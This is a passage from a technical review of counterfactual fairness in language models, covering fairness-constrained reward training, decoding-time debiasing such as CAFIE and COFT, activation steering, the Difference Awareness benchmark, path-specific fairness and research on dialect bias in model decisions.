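where π₀ is the model before training and β controls how closely the new model must stay to it. The next step assumes that a smaller disparity in the reward always leads to a smaller disparity in the model. This is not true in general, because the reward can also correct a bias that the model already has.

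Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women. Human raters prefer approval in 50% of comparisons for men and 69% for women. An ordinary reward model learns to score approval 0.81 higher than refusal for women. Training on this reward with β = 1 multiplies women's odds of approval by 2.25, which raises their rate to 60% and closes the gap. Under strict demographic parity, the reward model must match the raters' choices equally often for both groups. It can't exceed 50% for men, so its accuracy for women must also fall to 50%, and the trained model's approval rates stay at 60% for men and 40% for women.

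A second result limits how much any reward can increase a disparity:

disparity after training ≤ disparity before training + √(2 KL),

where KL is the divergence between the trained model and the original. It follows from Pinsker's inequality and is just as loose for long answers. In a 400-token response, it says nothing once the divergence averages 0.00125 nats per token.

In experiments with three small models, FARO reduced bias on the BBQ questions that lack enough information to answer. For Gemma 2 2B, the bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with demographic parity and to 10.6 with the version called counterfactual fairness, and accuracy on these questions dropped by about one percentage point or less. The baseline was the original language model, not a reward model trained on the same data without fairness limits, so the training data may account for some of the improvement.

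These scores come from using the reward model to choose among fixed answers. For free-form text, Choi and colleagues generated ten responses with the original model and used FARO to select one. The selected responses were less toxic, but the researchers did not test whether both prompts in a counterfactual pair received equally good advice.

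## Can outputs be evened out without retraining?

A company that builds on someone else's model usually cannot retrain it, but several methods can intervene while the model runs, without changing its weights. CAFIE and COFT change the next-token distribution, while activation steering changes the internal states the model uses to compute that distribution.

### CAFIE: comparing with other groups

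Banerjee, Java and colleagues (2023), in *All Should Be Equal in the Eyes of Language Models*, developed CAFIE, which takes five steps at each token:

1. Find the identity terms in the prompt with word lists, and write alternative prompts that name other groups.
2. Compute the next-token distribution P for the original prompt and Pᵢ for each alternative.
3. Multiply each token's original probability by the weight 1 − tanh(λ(P − Pᵢ)), which lies between 0 and 2. A token that is likelier for the original group loses probability, and one that is likelier for the other group gains.
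4. Average the results over the alternatives, giving more weight to those that differ most.
5. Mix the result with the original distribution, giving the adjusted version a share α.

Most tokens have very small probabilities, so the differences between prompts are small too, and λ has to be large to have any effect. Banerjee and colleagues use a λ of about 1,000 and an α of 0.99.

With those settings, the formula overcorrects for likely tokens. Suppose the next word is "nurse" with probability 0.6 and "doctor" with probability 0.4 when the prompt mentions a woman, and the reverse when it mentions a man. For the woman's prompt, the formula gives "nurse" a weight of 0 and "doctor" a weight of 2, so "doctor" has a probability above 99% after rescaling. The same happens to "nurse" for the man's prompt. The gap between the two prompts is now reversed and much larger than before. The correction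 roughly equalises the outputs only for tokens whose probabilities under the two prompts add up to about 1/λ, or 0.001.

The published results are consistent with some overshooting. For Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the CrowS-Pairs score for gender fell from 63.4 to 43.9, well below the target of 50. On StereoSet, which tests whether a model ranks "CEO" above "homemaker" after "He worked as a", Pythia's preference for stereotyped completions fell from 65.0% to 56.7%. The model also became worse at ranking meaningful completions above unrelated words such as "sky", doing so 84.7% of the time, down from 93.0%.

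Banerjee and colleagues also tried averaging the two distributions. With two groups, this would give both arms almost the same next-token distribution, as the token-level condition requires. But on a StereoSet score that combines fairness with language ability, averaging scored 65.5 for gender in GPT-2 Large, while the tanh formula scored 77.3. The fairness part of the score is highest when a model has no preference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped completions. It doesn't measure whether two arms receive the same output, so a method can score well by pushing against stereotypes.

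### COFT: blending and filtering

At each step, COFT runs the model on the original prompt and a masked copy, both followed by the response so far, and blends the two sets of logits:

blended logit = (1 − λ) × original logit + λ × masked logit.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 0 after the original prompt, and 1 and 1 after the masked one. With λ = 0.5, the blended logits are 1.5 and 0.5, so the first token's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

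If the other arm has logits of 0 and 2, its first token has a probability of 0.12, which blending raises to 0.27. The arms are now closer, at 0.73 and 0.27, but still far from equal. In general, if both arms have the same masked prompt, blending multiplies the log-odds gap between them by 1 − λ. Only λ = 1 removes the gap, but the output then depends only on the masked prompt.

The masked prompts may still differ between identities. COFT replaces a three-token term with three masks to keep the two copies aligned, so the number of masks can reveal something about the name behind them. The response can also reveal the identity, because once it has called the user "she", the masked copy contains that word too. Since some models assume that a user of unstated race is White, blending could also shift everyone's answers towards those for White users.

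After blending, COFT keeps a token only if its probability is at least a threshold τ in both the blended and the masked distributions. In the paper's example, police stop a Latino driver for a broken taillight, and the model has to say who probably received a ticket. The answer "the Latino driver" has a probability of 0.38 after the original prompt, 0.05 after the masked one and 0.12 after blending. With τ set to 0.06, the filter removes this answer because its masked probability is too low. It keeps "the driver", which has a probability of 0.34 after the masked prompt and 0.29 after blending.

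*COFT* reports that the method reduced standard bias metrics by 30% to 55%, with a median of 38%, across six models. For Llama 2 13B, the rate of biased answers on BBQ fell from 0.27 to 0.14, and a gap in hiring decisions fell from 0.184 to 0.118. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the gap fell by 26%, slightly below the stated range. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only slightly, from 47.9% to 47.5%. These metrics cover stereotyped choices, toxicity and gaps in decisions, so they don't show whether two users would receive equally good free-form advice.

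The abstract puts the computing overhead at under 11%, and the two main models each generated text about 10% more slowly. Elsewhere the paper gives a range of 10% to 25%. The model has to process two prompts at every step but can do so in parallel. A server already running at full capacity might slow down more.

### What COFT guarantees

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers with a known chance of including the right one. COFT uses a calibration set of texts whose true next token is known, and for each text it records the smaller of that token's blended and masked probabilities. If there are 99 texts and the permitted error rate, α, is 10%, COFT uses the 90th-highest value as the threshold. If a new text resembles the calibration texts, its value is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions in the ranking, so it has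 at least a 90% chance of meeting the threshold.

The guarantee is therefore

P(true next token is in the permitted set) ≥ 1 − α.

This does not make the two arms equal. The two tokens in the blending example could be "approve" and "decline". Both have a masked probability of 0.5. After blending, "approve" has a probability of 0.73 and "decline" 0.27 in one arm, and these are reversed in the other. With a threshold of 0.06, the filter permits both tokens in both arms. The true token is therefore always in the set and the guarantee holds, even though the model approves 73% of one group and 27% of the other.

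The guarantee mainly limits how often the filter removes a token it should have kept. A filter that permitted the whole vocabulary would always satisfy it. A token counts as "true" only if it appeared in the calibration text, which may contain stereotypes. When a user asks what salary to request, there is no single true next token.

The 90% guarantee is also an average over texts. If half the prompts concern men and half concern women, the permitted set could include the true token 100% of the time for men and 80% for women, and still reach 90% overall. Requiring the same rate for every group might not help. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave people prediction sets to help them make decisions. The sets led to unequal outcomes between groups, and equalising how often the sets contained the right answer made the inequality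 worse. Giving groups sets of similar size reduced it.

The guarantee covers one token at a time. For a response of T tokens, adding up the possible errors shows that every true token is in its set with probability at least 1 − Tα. With α = 0.1, this bound reaches zero at ten tokens, and responses in the main experiments could be up to 256 tokens long. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is loose for long texts and suggest calibrating a single score for the whole response. That would extend the guarantee to the full sequence, but the guarantee would still be about the permitted sets.

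A second result limits the total variation between the blended and masked distributions, once both are restricted to the permitted set:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2) / τ,

where KL is the divergence between the two distributions before filtering. With τ = 0.06, the bound is useful only if the KL divergence is below 0.0072 nats. In the "approve" example it is 0.11, which gives a limit of 3.9 for a quantity that can't exceed 1.

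The filter's strictness in practice is also unclear. The worked examples use a threshold of 0.06, which at most 16 tokens can meet at once, but the permitted sets in the experiments averaged about 10% of the vocabulary, or thousands of tokens. That many tokens can qualify only if the threshold is below 0.001, and at that level the filter would have kept "the Latino driver". On Llama 2 13B, blending alone brought average bias to 0.149 and filtering alone to 0.171, compared with 0.129 for both together. Blending therefore contributed more, but it has no conformal guarantee of its own.

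In *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2025) define a prediction set as counterfactually fair if each possible answer has the same chance of being included whatever the person's protected attribute. They score each answer once for every value of the attribute and combine the scores in a way that doesn't depend on their order, such as averaging, so the person gets the same set whichever value applies. Their proof that this guarantees fairness assumes a causal model that can be inverted to recover a person's background factors exactly, and their method is for ordinary predictions, not generated text. For a language model, equal sets would not be enough, because the model could choose "approve" for one identity and "decline" for another from the same set.

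### Steering the internal activations

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* calls its method MICF. It has four stages:

1. Create pairs of inputs that represent the same person with a different race.
2. Switch off one layer of the model at a time, to find where race has the most influence on the prediction.
3. Exchange activations between the two versions, to separate the effect that passes through that layer from the rest.
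4. Take the difference between the layer's activations for the two versions, scale it to length 1, multiply it by a chosen strength and add it to the layer's activations whenever the model makes a prediction.

The researchers made two kinds of pairs. In the first, they changed only the recorded race. In the second, they prompted Llama 3 8B to also change any other details that race would plausibly have affected. The second kind is closer to the 2017 definition, under which a change of race could also change the car a person drives. The researchers used an algorithm to estimate the causal links in the data and discarded the generated records that violated them, which were 32% of those in one dataset and 23% in the other.

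They tested MICF on TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, so the results provide little evidence about generated text. One dataset covers urinary tract infections in young children, and the other is COMPAS. The table shows how steering at a strength of 75 changed the effect of race, which is the average difference in predicted probability between the two versions of a person. A negative number means a smaller effect. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

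| Source of the steering vector | Effect, infections | Accuracy, infections | Effect, COMPAS | Accuracy, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, race only | −0.154 | −5.5 | −0.089 | −4.3 |
| COMPAS, race only | −0.125 | −1.0 | +0.165 | −2.5 |
| Infections, Llama edits | −0.021 | 0.0 | −0.018 | −2.0 |
| COMPAS, Llama edits | −0.088 | 0.0 | −0.046 | −0.6 |

The effect of race fell in seven of the eight tests, often on a dataset other than the one the vector came from, and rose substantially in the eighth. Vectors from the Llama-edited pairs lowered accuracy less, but also reduced the effect of race less. The two kinds of pairs differ in size and measure different effects, so this comparison is only rough.

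The method may not specifically target race. The researchers steered layer 10 because it mattered most, but switching it off reduced the effect of race by only 1.6%. Adding the same vector to every input leaves the difference between two versions of a person unchanged at that layer, so the gap in predictions can shrink only because later layers respond differently to the shifted activations. Strong enough steering could make the model less sensitive to all its inputs, which would also explain some of the lost accuracy. Steering with a random vector of the same length would help test this.

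Karvonen and Marks used a different kind of edit to reduce the hiring gaps they found in language models. They calculated the average activations for each group and took the difference as a direction, u, scaled to length 1. They then found the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction, and replaced every activation vector v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

If one group averages 3 along the direction u and the other averages 1, the method sets every input's value along u to the midpoint, 2. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this removes the difference between the groups along u. The researchers did this for both race and gender, at every layer and every token.

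The edit reduced gaps in interview rates, which had been as large as 12 percentage points, to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked on the résumés where a college affiliation was the only hint of race. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. These results are much stronger evidence for language models than the TabPFN results, but they concern yes-or-no decisions.

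Other attempts to edit race inside language models have had less success. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) identified individual neurons associated with racial groups in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then forced their activations to strongly negative values. This changed some biased predictions, but much of the bias remained. They conclude that information about race is spread across many parts of a model, so changing a few neurons is not enough.

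In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into more interpretable features, and found a feature associated with Black patients in Google's Gemma 2 models. When they asked the 2-billion-parameter version to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%. Removing the feature worked less well in more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from clinical notes.

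### Access, cost and lost information

These methods need different levels of access to the model:

| Method | Access needed | Extra work at each token | Has to find identity terms in each prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFIE | Next-token probabilities | One run for each alternative prompt | Yes |
| COFT | Logits | One run on the masked prompt | Yes |
| MICF | Internal activations | Adding one vector | No |
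| Karvonen and Marks's edit | Internal activations | A small calculation at every layer | No |

Many commercial models provide only finished text, so outside users can't use any of the four methods. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) proposes a workaround in which a separate model scores the text as it is generated. This requires neither weights nor logits. Editing activations takes little compute once the direction is known, but someone must first collect examples of each group and choose where to intervene.

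CAFIE and COFT can't correct for an identity term that they fail to detect. COFT accepts a list of terms or uses software that recognises names, nationalities and religions. In a test that randomly ignored 20% of the detected terms, COFT still reduced toxicity by more than half. Real detection failures are unlikely to be random, however. A detector might consistently miss dialect or membership of a particular alumni network, and the people affected would get no correction. Editing activations avoids this problem if the model represents such hints the same way as explicit terms, as the college results suggest it sometimes does.

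All these methods can also remove information that the answer needs. Masking "Jewish" in "The Jewish holiday begins at sundown" hides which holiday the sentence is about, so COFT lets users exempt particular terms. For terms that remain masked, blending shrinks every difference in log-odds by the same proportion, whether or not the difference is justified. Justified and unjustified associations can be just as hard to separate in features inside the model. The feature that Ahsan and Wallace found responds to cocaine use and incarceration, but also to preterm labour and gestational hypertension, which are more common among Black patients.

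## When should the answer change with identity?

A user who asks for notable female film-makers should get a different list from a user who asks for notable male ones. The two requests form a counterfactual pair, but the same list would be wrong for at least one of the users. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. If a fairness test includes them, it counts good answers as failures, and penalizing the differences during training teaches the model to give worse answers.

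### Clear cases and contested ones

Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which is more likely to be toxic than "That's so straight" because people on internet forums use "gay" as an insult but not "straight". A classifier that has to score the two sentences equally will either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark, and missing the insult hurts the more vulnerable group. They add that the size and direction of such asymmetries depend on the task and the users' culture.

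In other cases, the law treats groups differently. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that the US military draft applies only to men. A clothing store that bans headwear can refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, including wearing a hijab. A synagogue hiring an executive director may limit its search to Reform Jews.

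Many medical questions should get different answers for women and men, because sex affects which illnesses a person can have. Sudden pain low in the abdomen can be a sign of ectopic pregnancy, a life-threatening condition in which an embryo grows outside the womb. It would be dangerous for a chatbot never to mention this possibility to women just so that its answers to women and men matched.

In these examples, facts about biology, law or usage determine whether the answer should change. There are no such facts to determine whether birthday present suggestions should differ for a niece and a nephew, or whether a user's Korean name should affect restaurant recommendations. Some people would welcome a tailored suggestion, and others would resent the assumption behind it.

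### The Difference Awareness benchmark

Most fairness tests reward models for ignoring identity. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on equal treatment of groups. Only three both specified what a good answer was and required the model to recognise a difference between groups.

Their own benchmark has eight parts with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half the questions of each part, the right answer singles out one group, and in the other half it treats both groups the same. Four parts are descriptive, meaning that the answers are matters of fact. They cover religious populations, the make-up of occupations, US law and grounds for asylum. The other four are normative, so their answers depend on values:

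| Normative part | What the model has to judge | Value behind the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | Which of two assumptions about people is worse | Assumptions that match a stereotype do more harm |
| Harmful phrases | Which of two remarks is worse | Insults to marginalised groups do more harm |
| Affirmative action | Whether an occupation should try to recruit more of one group | Past discrimination in employment needs correcting |
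| Cultural appropriation | Who should avoid a costume, or who should get a paid role | Dominant groups should not profit from other cultures at their expense |

Wang and colleagues score each part with two metrics. Let A be the number of difference questions in which the model picks the right group, B the number in which it picks the wrong group, and C the number in which it treats the groups the same. Let D + E be the number of equal-treatment questions in which it wrongly picks a group. Then

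DiffAware = A / (A + B + C) and CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E).

DiffAware measures the share of real differences that the model identifies. CtxtAware measures how often the model is right to distinguish between groups when it does so, excluding B answers. A model that gets 600 of the 1,000 difference questions right and wrongly picks a group in 200 equal-treatment questions has a DiffAware of 0.60 and a CtxtAware of 0.75. Random guessing gives one third on both.

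In late 2024, the researchers tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two older fairness tests, BBQ and DiscrimEval, but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new metrics. Models with more general knowledge tended to score higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

A low score means different things in different parts of the benchmark. It can reflect a mistake about the law in one part, but in another, a model that always answers against affirmative action will score zero on DiffAware even if it can identify exactly which groups are under-represented. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject some of the normative values and advise against averaging scores across the eight parts.

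Two of the normative parts also have a design flaw. In the affirmative action questions, the occupations that call for extra recruitment all pay well above the median wage, and those that call for equal treatment all pay below it. A model could score well by favouring extra recruitment for well-paid jobs, without knowing who works in them. In the part on harmful phrases, the difference questions come from a collection of offensive posts and the others from mostly harmless biographical sentences, so a model could answer many of them correctly just by recognising offensive language.

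The scores are also sensitive to layout. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the questions in 22 layouts, running each layout five times. The layouts varied how the answer options looked and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. For a typical model and topic, layout accounted for 90% of the variation in DiffAware and 85% in CtxtAware. The rest was mostly sampling noise, so these percentages don't compare layout with differences between models. But on some parts of the benchmark, a model could rank near the top in one layout and near the bottom in another, so small differences between models mean little.

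### What happens when a prompt asks for no bias

A common way to reduce bias is to tell the model to avoid it. Wang and colleagues tried four such instructions on three of their larger models, and DiffAware fell in nearly every case. The drop was largest on normative questions, but some factual answers changed too. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would now say neither sex was. Instructions that stressed differences between groups raised DiffAware on normative questions but generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models also began to distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

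Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer the normative questions, then asked each question again with a request to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. The table gives DiffAware percentages for the three largest models, without and with that request.

| Normative part | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
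|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2 → 0.0 | 42.2 → 6.5 | 38.2 → 39.4 |
| Harmful phrases | 27.1 → 8.9 | 49.7 → 26.0 | 13.1 → 50.5 |
| Affirmative action | 76.8 → 4.8 | 29.2 → 20.4 | 11.8 → 5.1 |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8 → 2.1 | 62.7 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 28.4 |

Ten of the twelve scores fell. Asking the models twice may explain part of the drop, since GPT-5.6 Luna's scores fell with all three follow-ups that Zhang and colleagues tried, including one that only repeated the question. The models also had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason in writing first.

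The published accuracy figures imply that GPT-5.6 Luna got 44% of the equal-treatment questions on affirmative action right before the request and all of them afterwards, because it had almost stopped distinguishing between groups. Its CtxtAware would have risen from 0.58 to about 1, a perfect score, even though it now recognised only one difference in twenty, so neither metric means much without the other.

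Zhang and colleagues suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because that rule is easier to apply. They tested a two-stage prompt in which the model first decides whether group membership matters in the situation, then answers the question. This prompt gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 model-test combinations. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 76.8% to 89.7%.

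However, its accuracy on the equal-treatment questions fell from 44% to 14%. In the first stage, the model had decided that group membership mattered in 97% of the questions, but the correct figure was 50%. When the researchers supplied the correct first-stage decision, overall accuracy rose from 52% to 86%. The model could usually answer these questions correctly once it was told which kind each one was, but it could not tell the two kinds apart. Supplying the correct decision made much less difference on the parts about harmful assumptions and harmful phrases.

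### Allowing some routes and blocking others

The original definition of counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the protected attribute on the decision. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) relax this by dividing the causal routes from the attribute to the decision into fair and unfair ones. They consider a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair routes only. If every route counts as unfair, this is equivalent to the original definition, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out.

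Take a woman who tells a chatbot that she has sudden pain low in her abdomen and asks whether to go to hospital. Her sex, A, could affect the advice by two routes:

- **Through the possible causes, M.** Ectopic pregnancy is one of them for her but not for a man. This route is legitimate.
- **Through an assumption about the user, S.** The model may have absorbed a stereotype that women exaggerate pain. This route should be blocked.

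Write Ŷ(M, S) for the advice, M(a) for the value of M given her actual sex a, and S(a′) for the value that S would have if her sex were a′. For a person with her symptoms, path-specific fairness requires

P(Ŷ(M(a), S(a)) = y) = P(Ŷ(M(a), S(a′)) = y) for every possible piece of advice y.

The right-hand side mixes two worlds, because M keeps its actual value while S changes. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) calls this a nested counterfactual.

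Suppose the model's advice depends on an urgency score of 4 + 2M − S, where M is 1 if a pregnancy-related cause is possible and S is 1 if the model assumes that the user is exaggerating. Both are 1 for a woman, who scores 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. Both are 0 for a man with the same symptoms, who scores 4, so an ordinary swap test finds a one-point gap in her favour. Removing only the stereotype that she is exaggerating would raise her score to 4 + 2 − 0 = 6. The model underrates her case by one point even though it treats her as more urgent than the man. Penalizing the gap would pull the two scores together, possibly lowering hers further.

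The swap test can also miss a stereotype. If a possible pregnancy added one point instead of two, the woman and the man would both score 4, and the model would pass only because the stereotype cancelled out a medically justified difference.

Changing "woman" to "man" in the prompt changes both the legitimate and the blocked route, so it can't produce the mixed case, where only one changes. A tester could hold the cause constant by adding to both prompts that a scan has confirmed appendicitis. If sex makes no difference to what a patient with confirmed appendicitis should do next, any remaining gap between the answers comes through a blocked route. This works only when the tester can name the legitimate route and state its value in the prompt.

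Someone also has to decide which routes are legitimate. Chiappa and Gillam discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. They consider it fair for sex to affect admission through choice of department. A critic who thinks that schools steer girls away from certain subjects might consider that route unfair. The causal diagram shows exactly which route they disagree about, but it can't settle whether that route is fair.

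### Sorting the pairs before training

Nobody has a reliable causal diagram for open-ended requests, so researchers who train with counterfactual pairs usually try to leave out the asymmetric ones, where the answer should change with identity. Garg and colleagues excluded toxic comments from their penalty for this reason, but the penalty still affected those comments.

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) uses the language model GPT-2 to choose the pairs. GPT-2 computes the probability of the original post and of each version that names a different group, and the penalty applies only to versions at least as probable as the original. A stereotyped post about Muslims and terrorism becomes less probable with most other groups, so the filter drops those versions.

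On posts from the social network Gab, the filtered penalty cut the gap between swapped versions of neutral sentences from 1.99 to 0.87. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 73.3. Penalising all swaps of non-hateful posts lowered F1 to 70.0 and barely changed the gap.

The filter is only a rough guide. When the researchers had to choose which of two swaps better preserved a post, they agreed with GPT-2 only 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The filter also rejects only swaps that make a post less probable. If the post about terrorism had originally named Christians, changing it to Muslims would make it more probable, so the filter would keep the pair. The method wouldn't suit medical questions either, because "a woman with abdominal pain" and "a man with abdominal pain" are both ordinary phrases but can need different answers.

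Demir and colleagues sorted their pairs by what a correct answer requires. A pair is invariant if both people should get the same advice with the same depth and tone, as with cooking instructions. It is dependent if identity changes what a correct answer contains, as with requests for film-makers, some health risks and resources that differ between groups. It is agnostic if tailored and neutral answers are both reasonable, as with gift ideas or advice before a blind date. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels, following a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts.

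| Source of the prompts | Invariant | Dependent | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health questions) | 881 | 87 | 176 |
| Anthropic Helpful Base (general requests) | 575 | 161 | 213 |
| HelpSteer2 (general requests) | 281 | 49 | 77 |
| Wikidata People (public figures) | 0 | 82 | 0 |
| Total | 1,737 | 379 | 466 |

Only 8% of the health pairs are labeled dependent. That share may be right for questions about race and sex in general, but the labeling policy also favors equal treatment, because positively framed requests count as invariant by default and a dependent label requires citing the specific content that should differ.

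### Can a model learn both?

The training runs that compared five methods used only invariant pairs. In another experiment, Demir and colleagues mixed invariant pairs with dependent pairs and with prompts that mention nobody. They compared ordinary GRPO with two fairness methods, Reward Symmetrization and Transformed Reward Expectation Matching. They applied the fairness methods only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for all other prompts.

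Three language models graded the answers to dependent prompts on whether they used identity sensibly, whether their tone was appropriate, and whether identity made the content more useful. To give a high mark for usefulness, a grader had to name a specific claim or recommendation that improved on an identity-blind answer. Under ordinary GRPO, the overall grade fell during training because the answers used identity less sensibly and their tone became less appropriate. The grade stayed close to its starting level with either fairness method. All three trained models used identity to improve the content about equally well, and better than the starting model.

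The fairness methods also scored higher than ordinary GRPO on invariant pairs. On agnostic pairs, they scored higher under both the criteria for invariant answers and those for dependent answers. Demir and colleagues take these results as a sign that the model learns when an answer should change with identity.

The forced-choice tests give less support for this. On Difference Awareness questions that require equal treatment, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching kept its early accuracy while the other two methods lost some. On questions that require a difference, the other two improved and Transformed Reward Expectation Matching finished below both. A model that had become more inclined to answer "the same" would produce this pattern even if it were no better at judging when that answer is right. The DiscrimEval gap also grew to the same level under all three methods, so protecting the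 dependent pairs came with no improvement in yes-or-no decisions.

These findings can be compatible, because a model may write well-judged answers and still have a crude default when it must choose a letter. But the graders, who again saw only one arm at a time, agreed only modestly on dependent answers (average kappa 0.39).

### Who should decide?

Demir and colleagues say their labels contain contestable claims about when identity should matter, and they plan to release the pairs without the grading criteria. Some of the labels are easy to dispute. They labelled gift ideas agnostic, but treated a pair about Disneyland rides for a ten-year-old boy or girl as invariant, although the requests are similar. In another invariant pair, a Black or white user wants to save money. One model told the Black user about financial programmes run by the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation.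 The grading criteria for invariant pairs penalise advice that would change with the user's race, although a user might be glad to learn of such a programme.

One argument for equal treatment as the default is that users see only their own answer, so a woman who gets more timid financial advice can't know that a man would have been told something else. Group averages are also a poor substitute for facts about the individual. A model that recommends a fixed-rate mortgage to a woman because women earn less on average could ask about her income instead. Even Wang and colleagues, who argue for more awareness of differences, warn that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is discrimination and makes group differences seem fixed and natural. Equal treatment is also easy to audit, since anyone can change an identity term and compare the outputs.

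Wang and colleagues think the field has relied too much on equal treatment, partly because of that convenience. They argue that it lets researchers ignore history and social context, and they cite medical research in which models that ignored race were worse at correcting racial disparities. Demir and colleagues aim for invariance, but they also accept that a model gives generic and less helpful answers when it makes too little use of context. A user may mention being a woman because she wants the model to take it into account. Users can't always fix a generic answer by asking for more detail, because a patient who has never heard of ectopic pregnancy won't know to ask about it.

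Much of this dispute depends on what information the identity term adds. In the abdominal pain example, it adds information that the rest of the prompt lacks, and leaving it out could be fatal. In the mortgage example, income and job security matter more than gender, and the user can state them directly. The argument for tailoring is also stronger when users mention their identity themselves than when a model infers it from a stored name. The inference may be wrong, and users never offered their name as a guide to their tastes.

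Wang and colleagues suggest leaving the choice to the user when a request remains ambiguous. Their example is the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which doesn't specify gender. A translation system can offer both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". Similarly, a chatbot recommending restaurants or gifts could give a varied list or ask what the person likes.

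## What does invariance to identity terms guarantee?

Suppose that two users ought to get the same answer, and that a model passes a perfect version of the test, meaning that for every prompt in a set and every identity term on a list, swapping the term leaves the distribution over responses unchanged. The term then has no effect on how the model responds to those prompts or, by the data-processing inequality, on any decision or score that depends on the response alone.

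Invariance also implies that if two groups of users send the same mix of tested prompts, apart from the identity terms, they receive the same mix of responses. Real groups often send different prompts, so many of the claims in this table do not follow from invariance.

| Claim | Does exact invariance guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| A listed term has no effect on responses to the tested prompts | Yes |
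| Groups that send otherwise identical prompts get the same mix of responses | Yes |
| Groups that write differently get equally good answers | No |
| The answers are good | No |
| The same answer helps both users equally | No |
| Unlisted terms and untested prompts are safe | No |
| Whole conversations turn out the same | Only if the model is invariant at every turn and users reply alike |
| Approval rates and error rates are equal across groups | Not unless the groups' prompts are otherwise alike |

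### Groups that write differently

Suppose a model gives good answers to 80% of prompts in one writing style and 50% of prompts in another, whatever identity term they contain. One group uses the first style for 90% of its prompts, and another group uses it for 40%. Their shares of good answers are

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77% and 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%.

The gap of 15 percentage points is the 30-point difference between the styles multiplied by the 50-point difference in how often the groups use the first style. Swapping the identity term in any of these prompts doesn't change the output, so every counterfactual pair passes. A divergence penalty on those pairs would already be zero, so it would not reduce the gap.

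Research on dialect provides evidence of this problem. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, along with a second set of unmatched tweets. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompts never mentioned the writer's race.

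In an imaginary trial where a tweet was the only evidence, the models returned a conviction 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they returned a death sentence rather than life 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures show that dialect can shift a model's decision, though they don't predict real verdicts, since no court would decide a case this way. Further tests with Appalachian English and with noisy text suggested that the effect was not simply a response to any departure from standard English.

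When prompts mentioned African Americans explicitly, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, such as "brilliant", but when only the dialect signalled race, they were all negative, such as "lazy". Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the explicit associations rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For dialect it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be due to chance. An audit that only named racial groups would have detected the improvement but not the remaining prejudice.

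Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested three later models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, on the same matched tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated the African American English versions less favourably, and the gap generally grew when both versions appeared in one prompt, although this did not hold consistently across Llama models. Adding a label that named the dialect widened the gap further. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, but they named the racial group without showing any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues added the label to tweets already written in the dialect.

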